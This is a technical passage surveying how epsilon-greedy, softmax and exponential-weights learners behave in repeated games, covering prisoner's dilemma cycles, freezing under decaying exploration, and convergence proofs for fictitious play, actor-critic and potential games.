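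Dropping the fading makes the Nash equilibria themselves the rest points, but Abdelraouf and colleagues show that steadying the process with another filter on past payoffs fails for some equilibria. If strategy and payoff reinforce each other in at least one direction around an isolated mixed equilibrium, no stable linear filter that responds to payoffs with a delay can make that equilibrium attract nearby play. The mixed equilibrium of the matching game is of this kind. Softmax learners settle there when τ is above 1/2, but learners using rules in this family never do.

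## Epsilon-greedy Q-learning in two-player, two-action games

Softmax players change their behavior gradually as their estimates move, but epsilon-greedy players can change theirs abruptly. With two actions and ε = 0.1, a player chooses the action with the higher estimate 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. These probabilities swap as soon as the other action's estimate becomes higher, which also abruptly changes the opponent's expected payoffs.

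Because a Q-learner updates only the action it has just played, the preferred action's estimate also moves nineteen times as fast as the other's at ε = 0.1. Gomes and Kowalczyk (2009), in *Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-learning with ǫ-greedy Exploration*, put this into an equation for the average movement of each estimate:

$$\dot Q(a) = \alpha\,x(a)\,\big(u(a) - Q(a)\big)$$

Here x(a) is the probability of playing a. The predictions were tested on a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always gives a player a higher payoff than cooperating, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. With ε = 0.4, the predicted estimates closely followed the median of 5,000 simulated runs, but with sharper corners where a player changed its preference. Both players ended up defecting.

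### Four sets of rules

Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, studied the same process in the limit of very small steps. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. There are four possible pairs of preferred actions, and each pair has its own equations, or flow. The four flows for one player at ε = 0.1 are shown below, with speeds in multiples of α.

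| Player prefers | Opponent prefers | Estimate for cooperating heads to | Estimate for defecting heads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2.85, at speed 0.95 | 3.85, at speed 0.05 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0.15, at speed 0.95 | 1.15, at speed 0.05 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 2.85, at speed 0.05 | 3.85, at speed 0.95 |
| Defect | Defect | 0.15, at speed 0.05 | 1.15, at speed 0.95 |

Defecting is worth exactly 1 more than cooperating in every row. If the opponent never changed its preference, the player would always learn to defect. But a change in either player's preference switches the flow, usually long before the slow estimate has converged.

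A player's two estimates often become equal. If each would fall when its action is played, they fall together, because the player tries one action, its estimate drops below the other's, and the player switches. If the opponent defects and we ignore exploration, then at a tied value of 2, cooperating yields 2 less than the estimate and defecting yields 1 less, so the player must defect two thirds of the time to keep the estimates level. At a tied value of 1.5, it must defect three quarters of the time. Engineers who study switching systems call this sliding. It produces something like a mixed strategy, although at any instant the player still chooses one action with 95% probability. Rising estimates do not slide, because the action with the higher estimate is played more and its estimate rises further.

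### Six classes of games

Wunder and colleagues classify two-action games by their equilibria, and then by whether some outcome gives both players a higher payoff than the Nash equilibrium. If a game has two pure equilibria, the comparison uses each player's lower payoff from the two. The payoffs below are listed in order for the four outcomes, from both players choosing their first action to both choosing their second.

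| Game | Payoffs | Better for both than Nash? | Result at constant ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 1,0 / 0,1 / 0,1 / 1,0 | No | Settles at the mixed equilibrium |
| Spoiled Child | 1,2 / 0,3 / 0,1 / 2,0 | Yes | Never settles |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 1,2 / 0,0 / 0,0 / 2,1 | No | Settles at a pure equilibrium |
| Chicken | 15,15 / 1,20 / 20,1 / 0,0 | Yes | Depends on the starting estimates |
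| Deadlock | 1,1 / 0,3 / 3,0 / 2,2 | No | Settles at the equilibrium |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3,3 / 0,4 / 4,0 / 1,1 | Yes | Depends on the starting estimates |

The matching pennies result is consistent with the earlier point that an epsilon-greedy player cannot approach 50–50, because Wunder and colleagues define convergence by the proportions of play over a short stretch of time. The players still go around the four-step cycle, but exploration brings each player's two estimates a little closer on every lap, until the estimates tie and the player switches actions constantly. This effect weakens as ε falls because exploration causes it.

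Bach or Stravinsky is another name for the battle of the sexes. Whenever the players' estimated best actions don't match, one player's estimate falls until that player switches, and they are then at an equilibrium. In Deadlock, the second action is better for each player whatever the other does, and no outcome is better for both players than the one where they both choose it.

In Spoiled Child, a parent spoils or punishes and a child behaves or misbehaves. At the mixed equilibrium the parent averages 0.67 and the child 1.5. If the parent spoils and the child behaves, they get 1 and 2, so both estimates rise and the players stay there for a while. Then the child discovers that misbehaving pays 3, the parent switches to punishing, and the cycle starts again. (The simulated averages in the paper, about 2 and 1.2, cannot both be right for this payoff table, since no outcome pays the two more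 than 3 in total.)

Play in Chicken can cycle in the same way around the 15–15 outcome. When it did, the players' average payoff was at least 5.7, compared with 3.3 at the mixed equilibrium. The proofs for all six classes are sketches.

### The prisoner's dilemma cycle

Call the players Alice and Bob, and start them with high estimates for both actions. Wunder and colleagues divide what follows into four phases.

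1. In "peaceful cooperation", both prefer to cooperate. Their estimates for cooperating sit near 2.85, while rare trials slowly raise their estimates for defecting toward 3.85.
2. Alice's estimate for defecting passes the other first, and "aggressive war" begins. Bob now gets almost nothing for cooperating. That estimate falls until it meets his estimate for defecting, after which the two slide down together. Bob defects part of the time, which lowers the value of defecting to Alice until her estimates tie too.
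3. In "domination", both players are sliding. Play alternates between mutual cooperation and one-sided defection, and Bob's estimates keep falling.
4. Bob's estimates become so low that defecting beats them whatever Alice does. In this "rebellion" he defects steadily and Alice's estimates fall. If both then come to prefer cooperating, the first phase returns.

Players leave mutual defection when their estimates for cooperating are out of date and too high. Suppose both players' estimates are tied at some value v and both prefer to defect. By the last row of the first table, the estimate for defecting drops quickly toward 1.15, and the estimate for cooperating drops slowly toward 0.15. The estimate for defecting stays higher only if v is below about 1.21. Otherwise it soon falls below the estimate for cooperating. If both players prefer to cooperate, the estimate for cooperating becomes the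 higher one whenever v is below 2.79. So estimates tied between 1.21 and 2.79 lead back to cooperation if the players switch together, and players whose estimates start low enough defect forever. This also explains Gomes and Kowalczyk's result, since their players started with estimates of 0 and 1.

In the simulation by Wunder and colleagues, with ε = 0.1, the pattern never repeated exactly. The players averaged about 2.75 and 2.45, compared with 1 at the Nash equilibrium, because the peaceful phase takes up most of the time. If the estimate for defecting starts at 2, it takes about 12/α rounds to exceed the estimate for cooperating at ε = 0.1, and about 137/α at ε = 0.01. The length of the peaceful phase is proportional to 1/ε, and Wunder and colleagues conclude that play converges to cooperation as ε goes to zero. Each player could still gain 1 by defecting in any round of the peaceful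 phase.

### How much exploration ends the cycle

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call the earlier approximations inconsistent with each other. The difficult case is when both players' estimates for their two actions are tied at once, and there Wunder and colleagues had to choose how to define the limit. Banchio and Mantegazza instead use a standard theory of differential equations with jumps and assume that both players start with the same estimates.

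In their game, each player has two dollars and may put them into a pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. At g = 1.5, the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma above, halved and raised by 1.5, so the learning problem is the same. Cooperation can persist only if

$$\varepsilon < 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

For g = 1.5 the threshold is 0.42, and above it all symmetric starting points lead to mutual defection. Below it, some still do, while others lead to a point where the Q-values of the two actions are tied and stay constant. At ε = 0.1 the tied Q-values are 2.85 on the original payoff scale, and the players prefer cooperating 97% of the time. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) applies the same analysis to a donation game, in which a player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit the other, and also finds a rest point on the boundary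 between preferring cooperation and preferring defection.

A common schedule starts at ε = 1, which is above the threshold. If ε stays above the threshold until the players' estimates settle, both value defecting 1 higher than cooperating, and in this model they continue to prefer it as ε falls. If ε drops quickly, the players can enter the cooperative region before their estimates settle.

The cycle occurs because the estimates update at different speeds. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that if a player updates all its estimates at the same speed, it learns a dominant action whenever it has one. One way to do this is to update each action's estimate with the payoff that action would have earned that round, but a player that sees only the payoff it received lacks this information.

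### Freezing outside equilibrium

Now let exploration fade. Suppose Bob keeps cooperating, Alice's estimates are 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, her step size is 0.1, and she cares only about the current round. Each time she tries defecting she gets 4, so after n trials her estimate for it is

$$Q_D = 4 - 3 \times 0.9^{\,n}$$

Her estimated value of defecting is 2.95 after ten trials of it and 3.06 after eleven, so she needs eleven trials before defecting looks better. Half of her random draws are defections, so how long this takes depends on the exploration schedule.

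| Exploration rate in round t | Average number of trials of defecting, ever | Rounds until the average reaches eleven |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−0.05t) | 9.8 | Never |
| 1/t | Unlimited | About 2 billion |
| 1/√t | Unlimited | About 140 |

Under the exponential schedule, Alice gets the eleven trials of defection she needs in roughly two runs out of five. In the others she cooperates forever, though her payoff would be 1 higher in every round if she defected. Nearly all her trials come early, and after round 100 she has about a 7% chance of another. The 1/t schedule is GLIE, so a lone learner would eventually find the better action, but two billion rounds is longer than most experiments run.

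If Bob's exploration has faded too, neither player learns anything new. *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2021) proves that without exploration, Q-learners in this game always end in a fixed state, where each player's estimate for the action they are playing equals the payoff they receive. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both be fixed states. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) extends this to a class of games that includes price competition. In these games, players who stop exploring can stay permanently at any outcome in which both choose the same action.

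With a constant exploration rate, mutual cooperation is much easier to leave than mutual defection. Alice can leave mutual cooperation through trials she makes alone, because each one raises her estimate for defecting, and the estimate keeps that gain until the next trial. Leaving mutual defection requires both players to try cooperating in the same round, because a player who cooperates alone gets 0, which lowers that player's estimate for cooperating. With a step size of 0.1, they must cooperate together about four times before a lone trial undoes the progress. With ε = 0.01, a given player defects at random about once in 200 rounds, but both cooperate at random in the same round only about once in 40,000.

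Xu and Zhao use this asymmetry to prove that, with a fixed step size and an ε that stays constant over time, the long-run share of time the players spend away from the Nash equilibrium goes to zero as ε does. Wunder and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because they let the step size go to zero before ε. In that limit, the effects of random trials average out, whereas with steps of nonzero size, the players' estimates drift apart until both defect.

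Xu and Zhao's simulations support their order of limits. With a step size of 0.05 and ε = 0.00001, over a billion rounds, cooperation appeared only at g of about 1.6 or more, which excludes the game above. Reducing the step size to 0.005 raised this threshold to about 1.8, although it should have brought play closer to the small-step theory. Those players explored at a constant rate, whereas a schedule that ends exploration earlier leaves players with whatever behavior they have at that point.

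### Which equilibria survive the trembles

Exploration affects the outcome even when it fades slowly enough. Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975 that a believable equilibrium should survive small mistakes. A strategy profile is trembling-hand perfect if some sequence of profiles converges to it, every profile in the sequence gives each action positive probability, and each player's strategy in the limit is a best response to every profile in the sequence. Garrido-Merchán interprets an exploration schedule as such a sequence and concludes that epsilon-greedy learners implicitly aim at trembling-hand perfection.

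The conclusion holds once the players' estimates are accurate and their preferences have stopped changing, because their own play then forms the sequence. For example, in the earlier game where only (a, d) has a payoff of 0, the second player's random choices of d make b better than a, so (a, c) fails the test and (b, c) passes.

Epsilon-greedy exploration is stricter than Selten's definition of trembling-hand perfection, which requires only that the equilibrium strategies remain optimal under some sequence of increasingly rare mistakes. Suppose L is always the second player's best action. The first player's action T pays 1, 1 and 0 against L, M and R, while B pays 1, 0 and 2. The pair (T, L) is trembling-hand perfect because T is the better choice if the second player is more than twice as likely to play M by mistake as R. Epsilon-greedy exploration makes the two mistakes equally likely,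 so B is the better choice.

Learners may also fail to reach the equilibrium that the trembles favor. In the game with (a, d), suppose the first player's estimates start at 1 for a and 0 for b, with a step size of 0.1. The player must try b 22 times before a single tremble by its partner is enough to make it switch to b. If exploration fades before then, the players stay at (a, c).

Garrido-Merchán makes a parallel claim for softmax, that it aims at proper equilibrium. This is Roger Myerson's stricter refinement, in which a worse action must become vanishingly rare relative to a better one, however small the difference between them. Softmax does make costly mistakes rarer, but the claim fails in this game:

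| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| D | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The second player should choose L, and any chance of R makes D better than U. (D, L) is therefore the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, and no other profile can be proper because every proper equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect. In the QRE at τ = 0.5, the second player chooses R 12% of the time and the first chooses D 56% of the time. At τ = 0.2, the figures are 0.7% and 51%. As τ goes to zero, the first player's choice approaches an even split between U and D. D's expected advantage over U equals the probability of R, which shrinks like exp(−1/τ), much faster than τ, so softmax stops distinguishing the two actions.

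The even split is a Nash equilibrium, so McKelvey and Palfrey's result that limits of logit equilibria are Nash equilibria still holds. That result does not support the stronger claim about properness. Epsilon-greedy players with accurate estimates would choose D at any positive ε.

A softmax learner also makes a mistake less often the more payoff it believes it would lose. In the freezing example, Alice believes that defecting would lower her payoff by 2, when it would raise it by 1. At τ = 0.2 she would try it about once in 22,000 rounds, compared with once in 200 for an epsilon-greedy player with ε = 0.01. According to Xu and Zhao, this is why mutual cooperation can remain the long-run outcome as exploration vanishes under softmax but not under epsilon-greedy exploration. In Dolgopolov's analysis, the step size and the payoffs determine which of the two outcomes prevails.

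## Proofs that play converges when exploration decays

In the examples so far, players who lowered their exploration often cycled or got stuck outside equilibrium. But for several classes of games, theorists have proved that play converges to Nash equilibrium as exploration decays. The proofs require different decay schedules, mainly because they make different assumptions about what the players can see.

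### Players who see each other's actions

Suppose every player knows its own payoffs and sees what the others do. It can calculate what an untried action would have paid, so it has no need to explore. In fictitious play, such a player keeps a belief about each opponent's strategy and best-responds to it. Let σ stand for the beliefs about all players and b(σ) for the best responses to those beliefs. Each round changes the beliefs to

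$$\sigma_{n+1} = (1-\alpha_{n+1})\,\sigma_n + \alpha_{n+1}\,b(\sigma_n)$$

With α = 1/n in round n, the beliefs are the frequencies of past actions.

In *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, Leslie and Collins (2004) let players use any strategy in round n that earns at most δ_n less than a best response, provided that δ_n goes to zero. The step size can be any sequence that goes to zero and has an infinite sum, such as 1/√n, which gives recent rounds more weight. Players may also randomize. Beliefs then move toward the action each player draws, which adds noise, but the noise averages out if the step size falls faster than 1/ln n.

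Both common exploration rules fit this description. An epsilon-greedy player of matching pennies takes the worse action with probability ε/2, which lowers the payoff by at most 2, so exploration lowers the expected payoff by at most ε per round. A softmax player loses at most τ ln k, the same bound that applies to the gain from deviating at a QRE. These losses go to zero as ε and τ do.

Leslie and Collins prove that, no matter how fast the mistakes vanish, the beliefs can only end up where fictitious play without mistakes could end up under occasional small disturbances. Van der Genugten, who introduced weakened fictitious play in 2000 to speed up convergence in zero-sum games, had needed particular sequences of mistakes and a step size of 1/n.

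To see why the speed is irrelevant, compare the beliefs with the best-response dynamics, the differential equation that they follow when steps are small:

$$\dot\sigma \in b(\sigma) - \sigma$$

The equation uses ∈ because a player may have several best responses. One unit of time in it is a stretch of rounds whose step sizes add up to 1. With α = 1/n, the stretch that starts in round 10,000 lasts until about round 27,000, and with α = 1/√n it takes only about 100 rounds. Mistakes during a stretch can shift the beliefs by no more than the stretch's length, measured in the equation's time, multiplied by the largest mistake in it. As the mistakes shrink, the beliefs therefore follow the equation more closely over each new stretch. This holds even if the mistakes add up to infinity over all stretches, as they do when α = 1/n and δ_n = 1/ln n.

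One step in the 2004 proof needs repair. It assumes that, for all beliefs at once, near-best responses to a belief lie close to the best responses to it. Consider a matcher who believes that the mismatcher shows heads with probability 0.501. Heads pays only 0.004 more than tails, so always showing tails is a very small mistake, yet it is as far as possible from the best response. It is, however, an exact best response to the belief 0.5, which is very close to 0.501. *Robustness Properties in Fictitious-Play-Type Algorithms* (Swenson, Kar and colleagues, 2016) counts a response as nearly right if it is close to a best response to some nearby belief. Its result does not require the mistakes to vanish at any minimum speed. It also covers players who learn of one another's actions through a communication network and players who do not all move at the same time.

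### Where the beliefs can end up

The limit points of the beliefs form a connected, internally chain-recurrent set of the best-response dynamics. This means that from any point in the set, one can return to it without leaving the set by following the dynamics for long stretches and making a tiny jump between stretches. A Nash equilibrium is a set of this kind, but so is a closed cycle.

Whether decaying mistakes lead to equilibrium therefore depends on the game. In two-player zero-sum games, potential games, and generic 2×m games, all such sets consist of Nash equilibria, so the beliefs converge to the set of Nash equilibria. In a 2×m game, one player has two actions and the other any number, and "generic" means that a small change to the payoffs does not create or destroy equilibria. In Lloyd Shapley's variant of rock-paper-scissors, the dynamics have a cycle that remains even when the mistakes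 vanish.

Matching pennies shows what happens in the zero-sum case. Let p be the belief about the matcher's probability of heads and q the belief about the mismatcher's. Against these beliefs, the matcher's best response earns |2q − 1| and the mismatcher's earns |2p − 1|. Because the players' current payoffs cancel, the sum

$$W = |2p-1| + |2q-1|$$

is the most that the two together could gain by deviating. Under the best-response dynamics, each player's move toward its best response raises or lowers W by exactly as much as the other player's move does in the opposite direction. What remains is the fading of old beliefs, which gives

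$$\dot W = -W$$

so W falls by 63% in each unit of time and the beliefs spiral into 50–50.

With α = 1/n these beliefs are time averages, so the players may still switch actions in longer and longer runs, as they did in Garrido-Merchán's simulation.

### Payoff-only players at a fixed temperature

As described earlier, players who see only their own payoffs cannot work out how to mix from correct value estimates alone, a problem Leslie and Collins discuss in *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games* (2002). In *Individual Q-learning in normal form games* (2005), they show that learners who act on values alone cannot in general play a Nash equilibrium, although softmax learners can reach a QRE (called a Nash distribution in the paper).

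Their individual Q-learning uses softmax at a constant temperature and a shrinking step size α. Unlike in ordinary Q-learning, the player divides α by the probability of the action just played, up to a maximum step of 1. With α = 0.01, an action of probability 0.05 gets a step of 0.2, but only about once in 20 rounds, so all estimates move at the same average speed. Strategies converge almost surely to a QRE in two-player games that are zero-sum or give both players the same payoff. *Generalized Individual Q-learning for Polymatrix Games with Partial Observations* (Donmez and Sayin, 2024) extends convergence to networks of two-player games with any number of players, if the whole network is a zero-sum or a potential game. In its theorem, the weighted average of past actions converges.

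Leslie and Collins use the following test game, which is a zero-sum game apart from a rescaling of payoffs.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the first player chooses top with probability 2/3 and the second chooses left with probability 1/3. Softmax players at τ = 0.5 would instead settle at probabilities of about 0.69 and 0.47. The first player could then gain 0.12 by always choosing top, and further play at the same temperature would not reduce this potential gain.

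The 2002 paper also contains a remedy for the three-player ring, where players who all learn at the same speed cycle if the temperature is below 1/4. (It treats a three-player matching pennies game that becomes the ring if one player's coin has its sides relabeled.) The remedy is to let the players learn at very different speeds. Suppose the third player adjusts almost at once, the second more slowly and the first slowest of all. Near 50–50, the second player's log-odds then stay at −ℓ₁/(2τ) and the third's at ℓ₁/(4τ²), where ℓ₁ is the first player's log-odds. Putting these into the earlier equation for the ring gives

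$$\dot\ell_1 = -\Big(\tau + \frac{1}{8\tau^2}\Big)\,\ell_1$$

so a deviation dies out at any positive temperature. Each player now responds to neighbors that have already caught up with it. Leslie and Collins prove convergence both in this game and in Shapley's.

### Players who also store a strategy

To reach a Nash equilibrium, the 2004 paper has each player store a strategy π as well as the value estimates Q. Computer scientists call this an actor–critic method, with the strategy as the actor and the estimates as the critic. In every round the player draws an action from π and updates the estimate for that action with the payoff. It also moves its strategy a small step toward the softmax response β to its current estimates:

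$$\pi_{n+1}(a) = (1-\alpha_{n+1})\,\pi_n(a) + \alpha_{n+1}\,\beta_n(a)$$

The temperature of this softmax response follows a logarithmic cooling rule:

$$\tau_n = \frac{\max_a Q_n(a) - \min_a Q_n(a)}{\rho \ln n}$$

where ρ is a positive constant. Singh and colleagues have nearly the same rule for a single learner, but ρ sets how quickly the exploration may disappear. The rule puts a floor under the probability of every action. The lowest estimate is τρ ln n below the highest, so with k actions the softmax response gives the worst action a probability of at least

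$$\frac{e^{\min Q/\tau}}{k\,e^{\max Q/\tau}} = \frac{1}{k\,n^{\rho}}$$

Since the strategy is a weighted average of past softmax responses, it eventually stays above the same floor.

With ρ = 0.1 and two actions, the floor is still about 0.13 after a million rounds, and the true figure is higher. With only two actions, the gap between the estimates cancels out of the softmax formula, so the worse action gets probability 1/(1 + n^ρ), which is 0.20 at that point. This is equivalent to epsilon-greedy play with an exploration rate of 0.40. Even if one action always paid more than the other, the player would still choose the inferior one at least a fifth of the time after a million rounds, and reducing this to 1% would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ rounds.

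A larger ρ speeds things up, but the proof limits it. Let the strategy's step size fall like n^(−r) and an estimate's step size like m^(−s), where m counts the trials of that action. The conditions are

$$\tfrac12 < s < r \le 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0 < \rho < r - s$$

so ρ must be below ½. The strategy has to move more slowly than the estimates, because each player is trying to estimate payoffs that depend on other players' changing strategies. An action that the player chooses with probability n^(−ρ) waits about n^ρ rounds between trials, and in that time the other strategies move by about n^(ρ−r). The next trial corrects the estimate by a fraction of at least n^(−s). The correction outpaces the drift if ρ − r is less than −s, which is the condition above.

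Leslie and Collins used r = 1, s = 0.6 and ρ = 0.1 in their experiment. After a million rounds, an action at the floor is played about once every eight rounds on average, and the opponent's strategy moves by at most about 0.000008 in that time. The step size for the estimate is at least 0.00025, about thirty times as large.

Once the estimates are accurate, each player's strategy moves toward a near-best response to the other players' current strategies. This movement follows the same equation as fictitious play with mistakes, with strategies in place of beliefs. The strategies in use therefore converge with probability 1 to the set of Nash equilibria in the same three classes of games, even though the players see only their own payoffs and need not know that they are playing a game. In effect, each player plays the running average of its past responses, which is what converges in fictitious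 play.

In the test game, the two strategies spiraled toward the equilibrium over ten million rounds. At equilibrium, each player chooses one of their actions with probability 1/3. With ρ = 0.1, the softmax response gives the less valued action a probability above 1/3 until round 1,024, so before then the players could not have stayed at equilibrium even if they had started there.

### Exponential weights in potential games

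Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos (2017), in *Learning with Bandit Feedback in Potential Games*, prove convergence for a more familiar algorithm, exponential weights, which applies softmax to running payoff totals. Each player keeps a score Y(a) for every action and chooses actions with probabilities

$$X(a) = (1-\varepsilon_n)\,\frac{e^{Y(a)}}{\sum_b e^{Y(b)}} + \frac{\varepsilon_n}{k}$$

After playing action a and receiving payoff u, the player adds γ_n u/X(a) to that action's score and leaves the other scores unchanged. Dividing by X(a) makes up for the rounds in which the player did not choose a, so on average each score rises by γ_n times the action's expected payoff.

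This formula applies softmax to summed scores at a fixed temperature of 1, which is the same as applying it to the average scores at a temperature of 1/Σγ. With γ = 1/n, this implicit temperature falls like 1/ln n. With γ = n^(−2/3), it falls much faster, to about 1/300 after a million rounds. Softmax alone would then leave some actions almost untried, so the uniform term has to supply the exploration.

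The uniform term also limits the noise in the payoff estimates. If a player chooses an action with probability 0.01 and receives a payoff of 1, it adds 100γ to the action's score, so the estimate is correct on average but has high variance. A positive ε bounds the variance by keeping each probability X(a) above ε/k. If ε stays constant, play converges only to a δ-Nash equilibrium, where δ goes to zero with ε. If ε goes to zero, the variance can grow without limit, and the usual convergence theory does not cover that case.

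Cohen and colleagues extend the theory to cover it. In generic potential games, play converges to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1 if γ_n is proportional to n^(−β), with β above ½ and at most 1, and if ε_n decreases to zero so that

$$\frac{\gamma_n}{\varepsilon_n^2}\to 0, \qquad \sum_n \frac{\gamma_n^2}{\varepsilon_n} < \infty, \qquad \frac{\varepsilon_n-\varepsilon_{n+1}}{\gamma_n}\to 0$$

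The last condition comes from Cohen and colleagues' poster on the work. Their paper has γ_n² in the denominator instead, but that version and the condition on the sum cannot both hold when γ and ε are powers of n.

If ε_n falls like n^(−b), the first condition requires b < β/2 and the second requires b < 2β − 1. The third then holds.

| Step size γ_n falls like | Exploration must fall more slowly than |
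|---|---|
| n^(−0.6) | n^(−0.2) |
| n^(−2/3) | n^(−1/3) |
| n^(−0.8) | n^(−0.4) |
| 1/n | n^(−1/2) |

The poster uses γ = 0.05n^(−2/3) and ε = 0.1n^(−1/4), which lowers the exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.018 in 1,000 rounds. No permitted step size lets exploration fade as fast as 1/√n. Leslie and Collins's conditions also keep ρ below ½, so both proofs exclude the 1/t schedule that is safe for a lone learner. Neither proof shows that faster schedules fail, and Cohen and colleagues conjecture that their condition on the sum is stricter than necessary.

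The proof compares play with the replicator equation, which is the softmax learning equation without its entropy term. In a potential game, the common function Φ increases along solutions of this equation until play reaches a rest point. Every pure profile is a rest point, even if it is not an equilibrium, because an action with probability zero stays at zero. To rule out convergence to a pure profile that is not a Nash equilibrium, suppose play approached one. Some player would then have another action with a higher payoff, and since the scores are right on average, its score would eventually exceed that of the action in use. Softmax would then move the player away from the profile.

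Some simpler rules lack this safeguard. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, reviews rules in which a player raises the probability of the action it has just taken in proportion to the payoff. If all payoffs are positive, repeating a bad action makes it more likely, and without added exploration the players have a positive chance of settling permanently on a pure profile that isn't an equilibrium. A small constant rate of random choice prevents this. Early proofs that play then reaches a pure equilibrium required a potential function plus further conditions that are practically impossible to check for more than two players. Chasparis later showed that in coordination games with any number of players and actions, play with a constant step size concentrates on the pure equilibria in the long run if random choices are rare.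 The coordination property is much easier to check than the earlier conditions.

The theorem for decaying exploration gives no convergence rate. In *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games*, Dong, Wang and Yu (2024) prove convergence and a regret bound for a different payoff-only algorithm with explicit exploration. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) shows that algorithms of the exponential-weights family can converge extremely slowly.

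### Learning the payoff of every joint action

In *Convergent Learning Algorithms for Unknown Reward Games* (Chapman, Leslie and colleagues, 2013), players see one another's actions but do not know their own payoff functions, and the payoffs they receive are noisy. Each player therefore estimates its payoff for every joint action (a combination of one action per player). These estimates converge only if each joint action occurs infinitely often.

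A joint action that nobody currently favors occurs only if all players explore it in the same round. If N players each explore at rate ε_t and have k actions, the probability of this is

$$\Big(\frac{\varepsilon_t}{k}\Big)^{N}$$

The players explore independently, so they try the joint action infinitely often with probability 1 if the sum of ε_t^N over all rounds is infinite, and only finitely often if the sum is finite. With two players and ε = 1/t, the terms are 1/t², which have a finite sum. If each player has two actions, they try a given joint action by exploring simultaneously an average of 0.41 times over the whole game. With ε = 1/√t, the terms are 1/t, which have an infinite sum. With N players, ε must fall no faster than t^(−1/N).

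Suppose two players in the stag hunt both hunt hare and have never seen what two stag hunters earn. If they explore at rate 1/t, the chance that after round 100 they ever both try stag at random in the same round is about 0.25%. At rate 1/√t, they are certain to do so eventually.

As the number of players grows, this requirement quickly becomes impractical. The table uses ε = t^(−1/N) and two actions per player.

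| Players | Each player's exploration rate after a million rounds | Average number of joint random trials of a given joint action by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

After a million rounds, ten players would each still be choosing at random a quarter of the time, and they would most likely never have tried the joint action. Chapman and colleagues recognize this problem and, for games in which each player's payoff depends on only a few others, derive schedules that depend on those few.

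Players can find out whether a profile is a Nash equilibrium without knowing the whole payoff table. Each player only has to try its own alternatives while the others stay put, and such trials recur forever even when exploration decays at rate 1/t. All-hare is a Nash equilibrium, so the two hunters would end up at one even if they never tried stag together. Chapman and colleagues need the whole table because their players respond to remembered play, which may contain any joint action.

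One of their rules builds on adaptive play, which Peyton Young introduced in 1993. Each player remembers the last m joint actions, draws a sample from them and best-responds to the sample, using its estimated payoffs. With probability ε_t it chooses at random instead. In another rule, a player often repeats its previous action and otherwise switches to one that would have done better against its memory. For both rules, Chapman and colleagues prove that the probability of playing a Nash equilibrium in round t goes to 1 if

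$$\varepsilon_t = c\,t^{-1/(mN)}$$

The theorem covers generic potential games and, more broadly, generic games in which the players can reach a pure equilibrium from any joint action by improving their own payoffs one at a time. (In adaptive play, the sample must also be small enough relative to the memory.)

The proof has two parts. First, the noisy estimates almost surely become accurate enough, after a finite time, that each player makes the same choices as it would if it knew the true payoffs. Second, from then on, the players must explore often enough to forget where they started. Replacing a whole memory at random requires all N players to explore for m consecutive rounds, which takes mN random choices. This happens infinitely often if the exploration rate decays with exponent −1/(mN), but such a decay is very slow. The simulations with adaptive play had three players with a memory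 of eight rounds, so the exponent was −1/24, and halving the exploration rate takes 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many rounds.

Exploration this persistent also keeps players moving between strict Nash equilibria forever, although they stay at each one for longer and longer. Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, prove that play approaches one equilibrium and remains there. For games without such paths to equilibrium, Chapman and colleagues combine their estimates with regret matching, a rule by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. The frequencies of joint actions then converge to the set of correlated equilibria in every generic game. A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play in which no player, knowing the pattern and its own next action, would gain by choosing differently. This requirement is weaker than Nash equilibrium because the players' choices may depend on one another.

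The exponents of the actor–critic process do not depend on the number of players. Each player estimates only the average payoff of each of their own actions against the others' current play, so the players never need to explore in the same round.

### Strict equilibria, mixed equilibria and the zero-sum results

*Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) studies "follow the regularized leader" algorithms, in which a player chooses the strategy that maximizes its accumulated payoff minus a penalty for concentrating on few actions. With an entropy penalty, this is exponential weights. The paper proves that under these algorithms, in any finite game, an equilibrium is stable and attracts nearby play if and only if it is strict, meaning that every player would lose by deviating. Strict equilibria are always pure. For any probability below 1, play that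 starts close enough to a strict equilibrium converges to it with at least that probability.

The result is the same whether players see the payoffs of all their actions or only of the one they took. In the payoff-only case the players again mix in uniform exploration, and the conditions on the schedule are

$$\varepsilon_n \to 0, \qquad \sum_n \gamma_n\varepsilon_n < \infty, \qquad \sum_n \frac{\gamma_n^2}{\varepsilon_n} < \infty$$

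where the step sizes γ_n must also have an infinite sum. The condition on γ_nε_n keeps the total distortion from exploration finite and sets a minimum speed for its decay, which Cohen and colleagues do not require. Their poster schedule, with exponents −2/3 and −1/4, fails this condition, but γ = 1/n with ε = n^(−1/4) satisfies both theorems.

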